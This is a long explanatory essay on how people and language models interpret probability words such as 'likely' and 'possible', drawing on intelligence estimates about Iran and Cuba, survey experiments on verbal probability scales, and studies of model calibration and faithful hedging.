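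The allies who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine were right about the cost of an invasion but wrong to assume, as in 1962, that the other side's leader saw it too. The Americans read Russia's intention correctly, but many of their officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. No choice of words would have settled the disagreement between the allies, but a shared scale might have shown how wide it was if each government had been willing to put a number or a defined word on the chance of an invasion by a given date.

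### Iran's nuclear intentions

In 2005 US agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they wrote that "we do not know whether it currently intends to" do so, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted. But they opened the same estimate by judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They were equally confident that it had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure, according to the text in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*. They had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least "keeping open the option" of building a weapon.

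The agencies claimed to know why Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003, but not what it intended in 2007. These positions are consistent, because a government that gives something up under pressure may want it back when the pressure eases, or may have lost interest.

Newspapers simplified the estimate. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*, although the article did report that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. The headline described what Iran wanted, but the agencies had judged that Iran had stopped an activity. A footnote in the estimate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, limits "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and covert uranium work. It excludes Iran's declared enrichment, for which Iran was still installing centrifuges. Critics who wanted a harder line also took the halt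 as the main finding. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) called it a "stunning bombshell" that had set back efforts to contain Iran.

A probability scale would not have helped these readers, because they misread what the judgment was about. An AI assistant makes the same mistake if it answers "Does Iran want a bomb?" by reporting that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003.

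Later judgments have had similar problems. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. President Trump responded that June, "She's wrong" (Roll Call, 2026). The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites the same month and went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Time (2026) reported that Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

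In written testimony on 18 March, Gabbard stated that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium. She left this out when she spoke to senators, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). Instead, she told them that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and had "maintained intention" to reconstitute its enrichment programme (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran could intend to rebuild without having started, but it is harder to see how it could be trying to recover while making no effort to rebuild, unless the two phrases refer to different work.

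In these statements, as reporters quoted them, Gabbard gave neither a likelihood nor a confidence level for Iran's intention. Under a rule like Directive 203's, she could have given both. But senators would also have needed to know which claim the likelihood applied to: that Iran wanted to enrich uranium again, that it had started, that it had decided to build a weapon, or that it could have one within a given time.

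The judgment of intent also can't be checked against an outcome. If Iran never builds a weapon, that may be because it never meant to or because the bombing prevented it. In her 2025 testimony, Gabbard repeated the claim that Iran suspended its weapons programme in 2003, but this shows only that the agencies still held that view.

### What a single case can show

None of these cases is a clear example of a reasonable estimate that was unlucky, and it is hard to see how a single case could be, because one event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose that in September 1962 one analyst had put the chance of missiles in Cuba at 10% and another at 40%. The discovery of the missiles is evidence for the second analyst's view, under which they were four times as probable. Someone who had trusted the two analysts equally should now favour the second by four to one,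 but someone who had good reason to trust the first nine times as much should still favour the first by nine to four.

Famous cases are also a poor sample. Kent's office and its partners produced 500 to 800 national estimates a decade, and he maintained that hundreds of them had called events correctly. He was not a neutral judge, but historians do write more about the Cuba estimate than about the ones that proved correct. Measuring how often intelligence forecasts are right, or how often readers misunderstand them, requires counting ordinary cases.

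Much of the evidence about what people meant or understood also comes from memory. Gray gave his "three in ten" fifteen years after the landing failed, when it was more comfortable to have issued a warning than an endorsement. McNamara and Shoup explained their readings to an inquiry within weeks of the defeat. The Yugoslavia case is better evidence of misreading in this respect, because Kent asked his colleagues for their odds early in the year, before anyone knew whether the attack would come, though he did not publish their answers until 1964.

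## Experiments on how readers understand probability words and numbers

Kent asked a handful of his colleagues what "serious possibility" meant to them. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) contains the answers of more than 5,000 people who put a percentage on each of 19 phrases in an online quiz. One of the phrases was "realistic possibility", which British intelligence analysts use for a chance of 40% to just under 50%. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the open data that the median answer was 60%, so at least half of these readers took the phrase to mean a higher chance than British analysts are allowed to use it for. The middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that answers varied more for this phrase than for any other in the quiz.

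### How far readers differ

The table covers seven phrases. The first three columns of figures come from Kucharski's quiz. The last comes from *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), which reported how 27 British intelligence analysts understood such phrases. The analysts rated how well each multiple of ten from 0% to 100% matched a phrase, and the last column shows the average of their best matches. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the answers spread around the average.

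| Phrase | General readers: mean | SD | Middle 80% of answers | British analysts: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly unlikely | 9% | 12 | 1–20% | 18% (27) |
| unlikely | 19% | 11 | 5–30% | 28% (28) |
| might happen | 40% | 18 | 15–60% | not asked |
| realistic possibility | 57% | 21 | 25–80% | not asked |
| likely | 73% | 10 | 60–85% | 74% (20) |
| highly likely (analysts: very likely) | 85% | 11 | 75–95% | 83% (11) |
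| almost certain | 94% | 6 | 90–99% | 89% (15) |

The row for "unlikely" shows a problem with the American scale, on which the word covers 20–45%. An analyst who puts the chance of an invasion of Southland at 34% must call it "unlikely", but nine in ten of Kucharski's readers would take that to mean 30% or less. Kent's similar worry about "improbable" was justified, since the median reader in the quiz put it at 10%. The American scale also treats "improbable" and "unlikely" as interchangeable, but the median for "unlikely" was 20%. "Probable" and "likely" do seem to be synonyms, with averages of 71% and 73%.

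Professional experience doesn't seem to make people agree more on what the phrases mean. The analysts' answers varied more than the quiz-takers' on most of the phrases, though the tasks were different and 27 people is a small sample. Some of that variation must come from very odd answers, because an average of 18% with a standard deviation of 27 is possible only if somebody matched "highly unlikely" to a number above 50%. That person may have misread the phrase as "highly likely". Kucharski removes extreme answers from his analysis to reduce the effect of such mistakes, while Thimons's figures include them. These mistakes make readers seem to disagree about meaning more than they do, but people who skim an assistant's answer presumably make them too.

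Kucharski's respondents were volunteers, mostly British or American, and well educated. Older studies drew on other groups and got similar averages. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the results of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. The rule seems to hold for "highly" as well. "Likely" averaged 73% in Kucharski's quiz, so the rule gives about 86% for "highly likely", and the quiz average was 85%.

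*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, was less reassuring. For 29 of 35 expressions, the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Even "impossible" averaged 7%. The conflict with Mosteller and Youtz is smaller than it may seem, because a difference can be too large for chance and still be modest. None of the 21 studies used political material. Half gave the phrases no particular context, and most of the others were about medicine.

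A stable average is little help to an individual reader, whose interpretation may fall at either end of the range. But people agree fairly well on the order of the phrases. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Dhami describes a similar result for 119 CIA analysts, who together listed 170 probability phrases they used, though each analyst used their own list fairly consistently. Readers will therefore usually understand that an assistant considers an "almost certain" outcome more probable than a "likely" one, but they may misjudge how much more probable.

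### "Possible" and "unlikely"

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that answers clustered near zero and near 50%. A natural explanation is that some readers take "possible" to mean only that the event can't be ruled out, while others take it to mean roughly even odds. Ulmer and colleagues give a range of 17% to 89% for how people use and understand the word, with an average of 42%.

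Kent reserved "possible" for matters that could not be given odds, but readers assign odds to it anyway, at least when asked. In Kucharski's quiz, the everyday hedges "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" each had a median of 40% and a spread second only to that of "realistic possibility". When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, people split almost evenly. If an assistant has no idea of the odds and writes that Northland "might" invade, a typical reader could infer a probability higher than the 34% that a careful estimate would have produced.

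Readers disagree more about negative phrases such as "unlikely" than about positive ones such as "likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The standard deviation of the answers was 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely", and 21.1 for "very unlikely" and 12.9 for "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "likely" may direct attention to reasons why the event would occur, which gives readers something definite to judge. They also suggest that people get less practice in judging unlikely events because they notice events that happen more than events that don't. Smithson and colleagues had earlier also found that negative wording reduces agreement. In Kucharski's quiz,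 where the phrases stood alone, the spread of answers differed by only about one point between "unlikely" and "likely", so the effect may be much weaker outside a sentence.

Readers can also place negative words further from 50% than their positive partners. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz reported this pattern in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), except in expressions using "chance". If "likely" and "unlikely" were equally far from 50%, they would add up to 100%. Petridis and colleagues calculated that they add up to about 85% in the averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected. In Kucharski's quiz they add up to 92%.

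An assistant can therefore change its forecast by accident when it switches between saying that something is likely not to happen and saying that it is unlikely to happen. If it writes that Northland's troops will "likely" stay on their own side of the border, the average quiz-taker would read that as 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of a crossing. If it writes that a crossing is "unlikely", the same reader would take the chance to be 19%. But Wintle and colleagues found hardly any such asymmetry. Their averages for the two words summed to 102% in the intelligence sentences and 97% when the words stood alone, so relying on a fixed correction would be unwise.

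### What shifts a reading

The same reader can also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. One influence is the base rate, or how common such events are. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Wallsten and colleagues in which people read a phrase as a higher probability when it described a more frequent event. By this pattern, readers would take a "likely" exchange of fire at a tense border to be more probable than a "likely" invasion.

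People read the same expression as a higher probability when the consequences are worse, even when researchers hold the base rate constant. In an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), which Ulmer and colleagues also describe, readers took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common. Readers seem to allow for tact. People hedge more when they deliver bad news, so a listener who suspects that a doctor is being tactful assumes a higher probability.

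An invasion is both rare and severe, so these two influences have opposite effects, and the experiments don't establish which would be stronger. It is also unclear whether readers would think an AI assistant was understating a probability to be tactful. If they wrongly assume this, they will infer a higher probability than the assistant meant to convey.

Training doesn't stop context from affecting how people interpret probability phrases. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters who had learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases. Their interpretations still varied with context as much as other people's.

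Readers' own opinions may also affect how they interpret probability words. Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of these words in reports by the IPCC, the climate panel, correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no correlation between political orientation and people's best estimates for their intelligence sentences. This is limited reassurance, because they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, and most of their Australian readers probably had little personal stake in a sentence about, say, Afghanistan's future. A user in Southland who asks whether Northland "likely" wants peace has a much larger stake in the answer.

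Phrases also differ in what psychologists call directionality, which is whether they draw attention to the event happening or to its not happening. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, give the example of a friend who might come to an event. You would probably be more inclined to expect her if she says there is "some chance" she will make it than if she calls it "doubtful", even though people understand both as low probabilities. You might prepare for her arrival only in the first case.

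The choice of phrase can affect serious decisions. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. Political forecasts involve the same choice. "There is some chance that Northland will invade" nudges a reader in Southland towards stocking up on food, while "It is doubtful that Northland will invade" nudges them towards doing nothing. An assistant could write either sentence in good faith on the same evidence.

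Percentages can also influence which outcome readers focus on. Collins and Mandel explain that even low percentages tend to draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen, so a "20% chance" of invasion is closer to "some chance" than to "doubtful". This effect is probably less harmful with percentages than with words, because the reader also sees how large the chance is.

### Printing the range beside the word

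Institutions that use fixed scales usually publish a table and expect readers to look words up in it. Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers do this, using the American scale. They randomly assigned readers to four groups, which all read the same eight sentences, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". The first group saw only the words, the second had a link to the full table, and the third could hover over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

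Budescu and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments with sentences from IPCC reports. The table below shows how often a reader's best estimate fell inside the official band. The figures for the climate sentences are the ones Wintle and colleagues report.

| Material | Word alone | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence sentences | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| IPCC sentences, one study | 21% | 19% | 30% |
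| IPCC sentences, another study | not reported | 27% | 40% |

Hovering did about as well as the table, at 65%. Wintle and colleagues also asked readers for the lowest and highest values the writer might have meant, and measured how far that interval overlapped with the official band. If a reader gives 1–15% for "very unlikely", where the band is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for the word alone, 39% with the table, 40% with hovering and 66% with the range printed. This measure is a bit harsh, because a reader who says 10–15% is entirely inside the band but scores only 33%. The printed range did far better than the other formats on both measures.

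The table mostly failed because people didn't open it. Only 47% of readers with the link clicked it, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. In one of the climate studies, people opened the table about one time in eight. Readers who used the table or the hover feature at least once did better than the others in their groups, with overlaps of 44% and 49%, but still much worse than those who saw the range in the text. They had not looked up every word, and they may have been more careful readers to begin with. If an assistant uses a fixed scale and explains it on a help page, readers will probably understand its probability words about as well as they would from the words alone.

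In the intelligence experiment, about 18% of answers fell outside the intended range even when readers had that range in front of them. Readers tended to give more extreme figures for "likely" and "unlikely" than the scale specifies, even in the group that saw the ranges. People who did better on a short numeracy test gave intervals that matched the scale's ranges somewhat more closely, with a correlation of 0.25.

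The climate results are so much worse that the IPCC's scale is probably part of the reason. In one study by Budescu and colleagues, readers barely distinguished "unlikely" (44% on average) from "likely" (54%). In the intelligence experiment, the averages were 29% and 73%. The IPCC's bands overlap, which may confuse readers, and some state only one limit, as in "greater than 66%". Wintle and colleagues mention an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers interpreted the terms less cautiously and more accurately when they saw both limits ("66–100%").

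The intelligence experiment is the closest available test of political forecasts. The example Wintle and colleagues print is a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan will "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and it contains no claim about anyone's motive. A printed range would presumably also make "it is likely (55–80%) that Northland wants concessions" clearer, because readers wouldn't have to guess the number. But the range can't show whether the writer means that concessions are Northland's only motive, its main one, or one of several.

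### Fitting the scale to its readers

Another remedy is to change the bands to match what people already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues tried this with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts. They used the analysts' ratings to draw a curve for each phrase, showing how well it fitted each percentage, and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. They checked the new scale against the judgments of the 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of those judgments fell inside the new bands, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British scale of the time. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

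Ho and colleagues also built a scale for the IPCC's probability words, using American readers' interpretations, and tested it on British and Australian readers. Between 40% and 50% of the British and Australian readers' interpretations fell within the new scale's ranges, compared with 25% to 27% within the IPCC's ranges, even though these readers could consult the IPCC's table.

These gains come partly from wider ranges. The IPCC's "very likely" covers 10 percentage points, while Ho and colleagues' version covers 25, so readers' estimates are much more likely to fall within it. In their climate scale, "likely" runs from 40% to 75%. That range may accurately reflect how people read those sentences, but a forecaster who calls a 40% chance "likely" will confuse anyone who expects the word to mean more than half. A scale matched to the average reader also doesn't help readers whose interpretations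 are far from the average.

The ratings suggest that people may not be able to distinguish seven levels of likelihood by words alone. On average, the Canadian analysts matched "very likely" to 82.9% and "almost certainly" to 83.5%, and they also barely distinguished "remote chance" from "very unlikely". Kucharski's respondents separated "highly likely" from "almost certain" by about nine percentage points, so the Canadian result may be due to a small sample.

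When the evidence doesn't justify a number alone, Ho and colleagues recommend combining words with numbers, and they note that the range need not be the standard one. A writer with good evidence could say "very likely, between 90% and 95%" even if the scale defines "very likely" as anything above 85%.

### What numbers do to trust and decisions

People who make forecasts tend to prefer words, while people who receive them tend to prefer numbers. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1990s that found this pattern, and note that the preference varies with the subject. Some forecasters prefer words because a number is easy to check, and a forecaster who gives a low one may look foolish if the event occurs.

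Experiments suggest that numbers protect a forecaster's credibility better than words when an improbable event happens, which is the case that worries forecasters most. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017, 2018), whose work Collins and Mandel summarise, asked people to rate forecasters before and after such an event. The format made no significant difference beforehand, but afterwards forecasters who had said "20%" kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". A range of 10–30% gave the same protection, so readers were not simply rewarding precision.

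Jenkins and colleagues had tested only forecasts that seemed to turn out wrong. Collins and Mandel also tested forecasts that turned out right. They asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine a financial adviser who says that a stock is "unlikely" to rise substantially or has "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Others read "likely" or "about a 70% chance". The participants then imagined following the forecast, learned what the stock did, and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

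When the stock rose despite the low-probability forecast, the adviser who had said "20%" scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than the one who had said "unlikely". When it fell, as the forecast implied it would, the adviser who had said "unlikely" scored 0.80 higher. Words and numbers did equally well for the high-probability forecasts. A second experiment found the same pattern.

Collins and Mandel explain this by directionality. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the blame if the advice costs money and the credit if it saves money. "A 20% chance" is much less clear as advice. In the second experiment, participants judged that words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, and that numbers did the reverse. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should separate forecasts from advice, giving numbers for the forecast and arguments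 for the advice.

Their results don't show that numbers are better for a forecaster's reputation overall. Events with a 20% chance fail to happen four times out of five, so on these figures a well-calibrated forecaster would gain from saying "unlikely" much more often than lose from it. The participants judged a single forecast, though, and a client who follows an adviser for years may judge differently. Numbers also let users who want a forecast see what it is and decide for themselves what to do, which is a better reason for an assistant to prefer them than its own reputation. The experiments also show how readily people judge a forecast by a single outcome. Participants rated the adviser's accuracy after one result, and even the researchers classed a 20% forecast as "inaccurate" when the event occurred.

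The evidence above comes from investment advice and risk forecasts. The evidence from intelligence work is less formal. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit that put numbers out of ten next to its probability words from 2004 to 2011. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, analysts resisted at first but got used to it, and he thought the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments themselves. His account matches what readers told the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1976, but he was reporting on his own project and had no comparison group.

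Readers must interpret numbers too. Ho and colleagues point out that a reader may take 70% to mean exactly, about, at least or at most 70%. More than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, and one person in five rounded every answer. People who think in such coarse steps will probably gain little from the difference between 70% and 72%.

### Readers of AI answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the forecaster was a person or an institution. Readers may treat an AI system differently, and some evidence suggests they trust it too much. According to Petridis and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people systematically overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, whether or not the model was more accurate.

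Readers of AI answers may also have had little practice interpreting hedges. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses. Models have changed a great deal since then, but readers who got used to chatbots that rarely hedged might ignore an occasional "probably" or take it as a sign of serious doubt. These two reactions call for opposite corrections.

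According to Ulmer and colleagues, studies of human speakers suggest that confident people are more persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove to be wrong, and that trust in people who hedged holds up better. This effect depends on listeners finding out who was wrong. Users may never learn that an assistant's confident account of a motive was wrong, so an assistant that habitually overstated its certainty about motives would lose very little trust.

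The finding about length is a particular problem for questions about motives. Careful answers to these questions tend to be long because they set out several explanations and the evidence for each. If readers take length as a sign of accuracy, a long answer could leave them more confident in the assistant's preferred explanation than a one-line guess would. None of the political material above measured this effect.

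## Tests of what language models mean by "likely" and whether their confidence is right

Suppose an assistant writes that Northland will "likely" withdraw. The average respondent in Kucharski's quiz would take that to mean a 73% chance, which could be misleading in three ways. The assistant may use "likely" to mean a different probability. It may use it to mean 73%, but write "likely" both for answers it would repeat every time and for answers it would contradict if asked again. Or half of the things it calls "likely" may turn out to be false.

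Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its text, in words or numbers. Internal confidence is the certainty researchers infer from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If the two match, the model expresses its uncertainty faithfully, whether or not its answers are correct. A model that names the same wrong city as a country's capital in all twenty tries, and calls the answer certain each time, is faithful but badly calibrated, because the answers it calls certain are wrong.

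### From words to numbers and back

In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues published a test of 19 models, from small ones such as Mistral-7B up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked how probable the described event was on a scale from 0 to 100. In one condition the model had to reply with a single number, and in the other it also gave a short explanation. They asked each model each question ten times and compared the average answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected.

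The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and came fairly close to the human averages. They hardly varied on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers than people on the other words. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also differed most from one another on that word. The prompt may have contributed to this because it described 50 as a coin flip, and a model with no firm reading of "possible" could easily default to that number. Petridis and colleagues tried only one wording, so they can't rule this out.

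If a model uses these words in its answers with the same upward shift as when it translates them into numbers, readers will underestimate the model's probabilities. A reader in Southland who is told that an invasion is "unlikely" will picture a lower chance than the model's own figure.

The shift looked larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. When the models gave single numbers, the difference averaged 2.1 percentage points. The median was only 0.9, so a few models probably account for much of the average. The result was borderline significant (p = 0.05 in one test and p = 0.067 in another), and when the models explained their answers, the difference was not significant. Nineteen models are too few to detect a small effect reliably, and a two-point difference would matter little compared with the disagreement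 among human readers.

Asking for explanations made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange failures. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a 50% chance for lack of context, and once gave it 90%. GPT-OSS-20B misunderstood the task on "almost certain" and answered 1%, its estimate of how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing. Several larger models became less consistent on "possible" when asked to explain, perhaps because they interpreted the word differently on different tries, as people do.

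Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model translated consistently between numbers and phrases. They picked a number at random, asked the model for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. If a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10 points. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

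GPT-5.5 had an average error of 4.5 points, GPT-5 had 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.6. A model that uses only 15 different values can't get its average error below about 1.7 points. Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B did worse than they would have by always answering 50, and Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Large models therefore seem to use probability words with fairly stable meanings, but a developer who builds an assistant on a small model can't assume that it will.

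Earlier models also gave some words higher probabilities than people did. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models with 123 survey respondents on 17 phrases. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 phrases in this first version, and on 13 in the version published in a journal in 2026, according to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026). People put "likely" at about two-thirds, while GPT-4 put it at about four-fifths. The size of that gap depends partly on who is surveyed, since Kucharski's respondents averaged 73%. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but the older GPT-3.5 was closer to people overall.

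A statistically significant difference can still be small. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differ from each other, or less, according to a summary in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). The language of the prompt could matter much more. In Tang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts.

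Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a task closer to what an analyst does. They showed it 20 measurements, such as the heights of specimens, and asked it to choose one of several phrases to describe the probability that the next measurement would fall in a given range. GPT-4 scored better than chance on all four of their measures of consistency, but well below perfect. It often kept using the same phrase when the probability rose.

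### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Assistants also have to report other people's probability words. Belem and colleagues gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. Seven of the models matched the human consensus more closely than a typical individual did.

Belem and colleagues then switched from claims nobody could check to true and false claims about general knowledge. The task was still to judge the speaker's certainty, so the truth of the claim shouldn't have mattered. But the six best models gave the same words lower numbers when the claim was false, by 7 points on average and by far more for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. The researchers used the truth of a claim as a stand-in for the model's own belief, after checking that this was reasonable, and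 concluded that the models were confusing their own certainty with the speaker's.

In June 2024 they also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two invented studies whose scientists thought their finding "probable". For the study on human causes of climate change, ChatGPT used the word "conclude". For the study linking vaccines to autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible" link. Readers would not learn from these headlines that both teams had expressed the same confidence, though many editors would prefer the weaker wording for the vaccine study.

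The same problem could arise when a user asks for a summary of an analyst's view that Northland "likely" wants war, if the model's training inclines it to another explanation. The models tested are now old. Petridis and colleagues presented words without any claim attached, so their results don't show whether newer models still do this.

### Faithful expression

A model can translate "likely" correctly when someone asks and still use it badly in an answer. To test this, researchers compare the wording of an answer with the model's internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did so as follows:

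1. They ask a question and pick out the claims in the model's answer.
2. They ask the same question 20 more times. A second model checks whether each new answer contradicts the original claim, and the share that doesn't is the internal confidence.
3. The second model rates how decisive the original wording sounds, using a table of how people understand probability words.
4. They subtract the absolute difference between decisiveness and internal confidence from 1.

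Suppose a model names a film's director without hedging, which counts as a decisiveness of 1, and 8 of the 20 further answers name someone else. The model's internal confidence is 0.6, so the answer scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the model had written that this person was "likely" the director, the score would have been close to 1, because the table ties "likely" to 55–70%.

Eikema and colleagues calculate an overall score by sorting the answers into ten bands of internal confidence and averaging across the bands. A model that never hedges scores close to 1 in the top band and close to 0 in the bottom one, so its overall score is about 0.5. A model that hedges at random also scores about 0.5.

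They then trained three models to hedge faithfully. For each of 5,654 factual questions, they sampled ten answers, measured the agreement, and added to each answer the hedge that matched its level of agreement in the human word table. A claim with 45% agreement became "possible" and one with 85% "very likely". They trained each model on its own hedged answers, without telling it which were correct. In one version they put the hedge within the sentence, and in another they added it at the end.

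| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge in the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training helped much more than asking for hedges, which helped only a little. The gains from training carried over to two other sets of factual questions, and accuracy on the three sets fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.80 after training on a different list of words and 0.81 with numbers instead of words. The choice of vocabulary therefore seems to make little difference to whether a model can learn it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to use an official scale.

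The trained answers could read oddly, though. Asked who directed Two of Us, a model replied "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". When a model's answers are scattered over many names, even its best guess has a low probability. About a third of OLMo's answers used "impossible", the table's term for any probability up to 10%. Motive questions could produce the same effect. If five explanations of the Northland build-up each have a 20% chance of being the main one, an assistant can accurately call the one it offers "unlikely", but it needs to add that the others are no likelier.

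All these scores depend on how people understand the hedges. A model might instead use "perhaps" in its own way, but consistently enough that a developer could learn the model's meaning and translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

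The average internal confidence behind each hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions. GPT-5's average for a hedge differed from its internal confidence by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on other kinds of question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for different hedges were also close together, even though the models' internal confidence typically ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. For most models, the hedges fell in a similar order from one task to the next, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

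So users can learn something about a model's internal confidence from whether it hedges, but much less from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly". This fits with the results of Petridis and colleagues, because a model can know what the words mean without applying them to its own uncertainty. Instructions that only define "likely" as 55–80% add little, since large models mostly know what such words mean already. The training by Eikema and colleagues addressed the harder problem of getting the model to choose the right word for a particular answer.

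Stating confidence as a number doesn't necessarily make it accurate. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on 2,487 questions of the kind that American medical students face. All the models stated confidence above 80%, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to the answer options were a better guide to their reliability than their stated confidence, because these probabilities were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

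### Calibration error

The most common measure of whether stated confidence is right is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. An example with 100 invented answers shows how the formula works.

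| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 20 | 65% | 12 (60%) | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 80–89% | 30 | 85% | 21 (70%) | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 40 (80%) | 16 points | 8.0 |

The calibration error is 13.5 points, though this depends partly on where the researchers draw the bands. Like any pure calibration measure, it also does not capture discrimination. A model that gave 73% for every answer would have an error of 0, since 73 of these answers are right.

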